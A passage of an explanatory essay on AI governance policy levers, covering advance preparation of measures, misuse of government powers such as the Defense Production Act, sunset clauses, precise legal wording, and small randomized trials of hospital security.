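Planners who begin with available levers may spend all their time on small reforms, because people often treat a 5% chance as zero. The formula can still favour an unlikely option, since B starts with only a 5% chance and comes out ahead on the first estimate. Planners may also favour whatever needs the fewest people to agree. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why executive actions, such as using the Defense Production Act, tempt those who want quick results, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

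It is best to prepare a lever before people want to use it. Supporters of the three chip measures in the defence bill had drafts ready when the Megaspeed scandal made Congress more receptive. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a similar approach for government as a whole, which is to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to act later.

Such preparation is easy to neglect, but a government without it will lose time in a crisis finding out whom to call. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say too little about responding to them. Everyone benefits a little from a good response system, but only a few organisations pay for it, so they spend too little. Mengesha proposes commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent forums for coordination.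 Chatham House, a British think tank, similarly recommends emergency channels between decision-makers and greater use of existing networks of technical experts.

Preparation still can't replace political will, which the players in Intelligence Rising lacked.

### Using a lever for another purpose

A government can use a power for purposes its designers did not want. The Pentagon used a supply-chain law against an American company that had refused a contract term. The US government once used weapons export controls to open a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Barnett and Scher concede that an Off Switch could also serve an authoritarian government, but they hope that careful design and enforcement by several countries would reduce the danger.

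A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it, which gives them a regular chance to stop abuse. But the power can still be abused before that date. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with Defense Production Act powers that were due to expire that September. A sunset clause can also end a useful power, such as the one Biden's reporting order relied on.

Precise wording in a law protects people as soon as the law takes effect. Anthropic won in California under a law about sabotage by an "adversary", but lost in Washington under one that covers "any person". A chip-tracking law could likewise specify who may see the data and for what purposes, and require a court order for anything else. Legislators should set these limits before the system exists, since officials will be reluctant to give up data they already use.

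### Deciding without measurements

Few people have measured the effects of these levers, so the effects in a real ranking would be guesses. Small trials could improve some of those guesses. Suppose a government has money to test security at 200 of 400 hospitals this year. It could choose the 200 at random and, a year later, have outside testers try to break into a sample from both groups. If the first 200 were no harder to break into than the rest, the government could spend the next year's money on something else. This trial would cost little extra, because half the hospitals had to wait anyway.

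A national law or a treaty is much harder to test, because there is no second country that is the same in every other way. If donors insist on trials, they will favour hospital security over chip tracking merely because there are many hospitals to run them in. For levers that governments can't test, advocates can at least say in advance what would change their minds. Dasdan says he would count a verifiable voluntary pause in AI development, lasting at least a year and including the major developers, as evidence against his account. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 doesn't qualify, since it involves one company and covers only general release.

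Governments can also practise using levers they hope never to need. The United States and China could send a test alert through their new channel to see how long a reply takes and whether the alert reaches someone with the authority to act.
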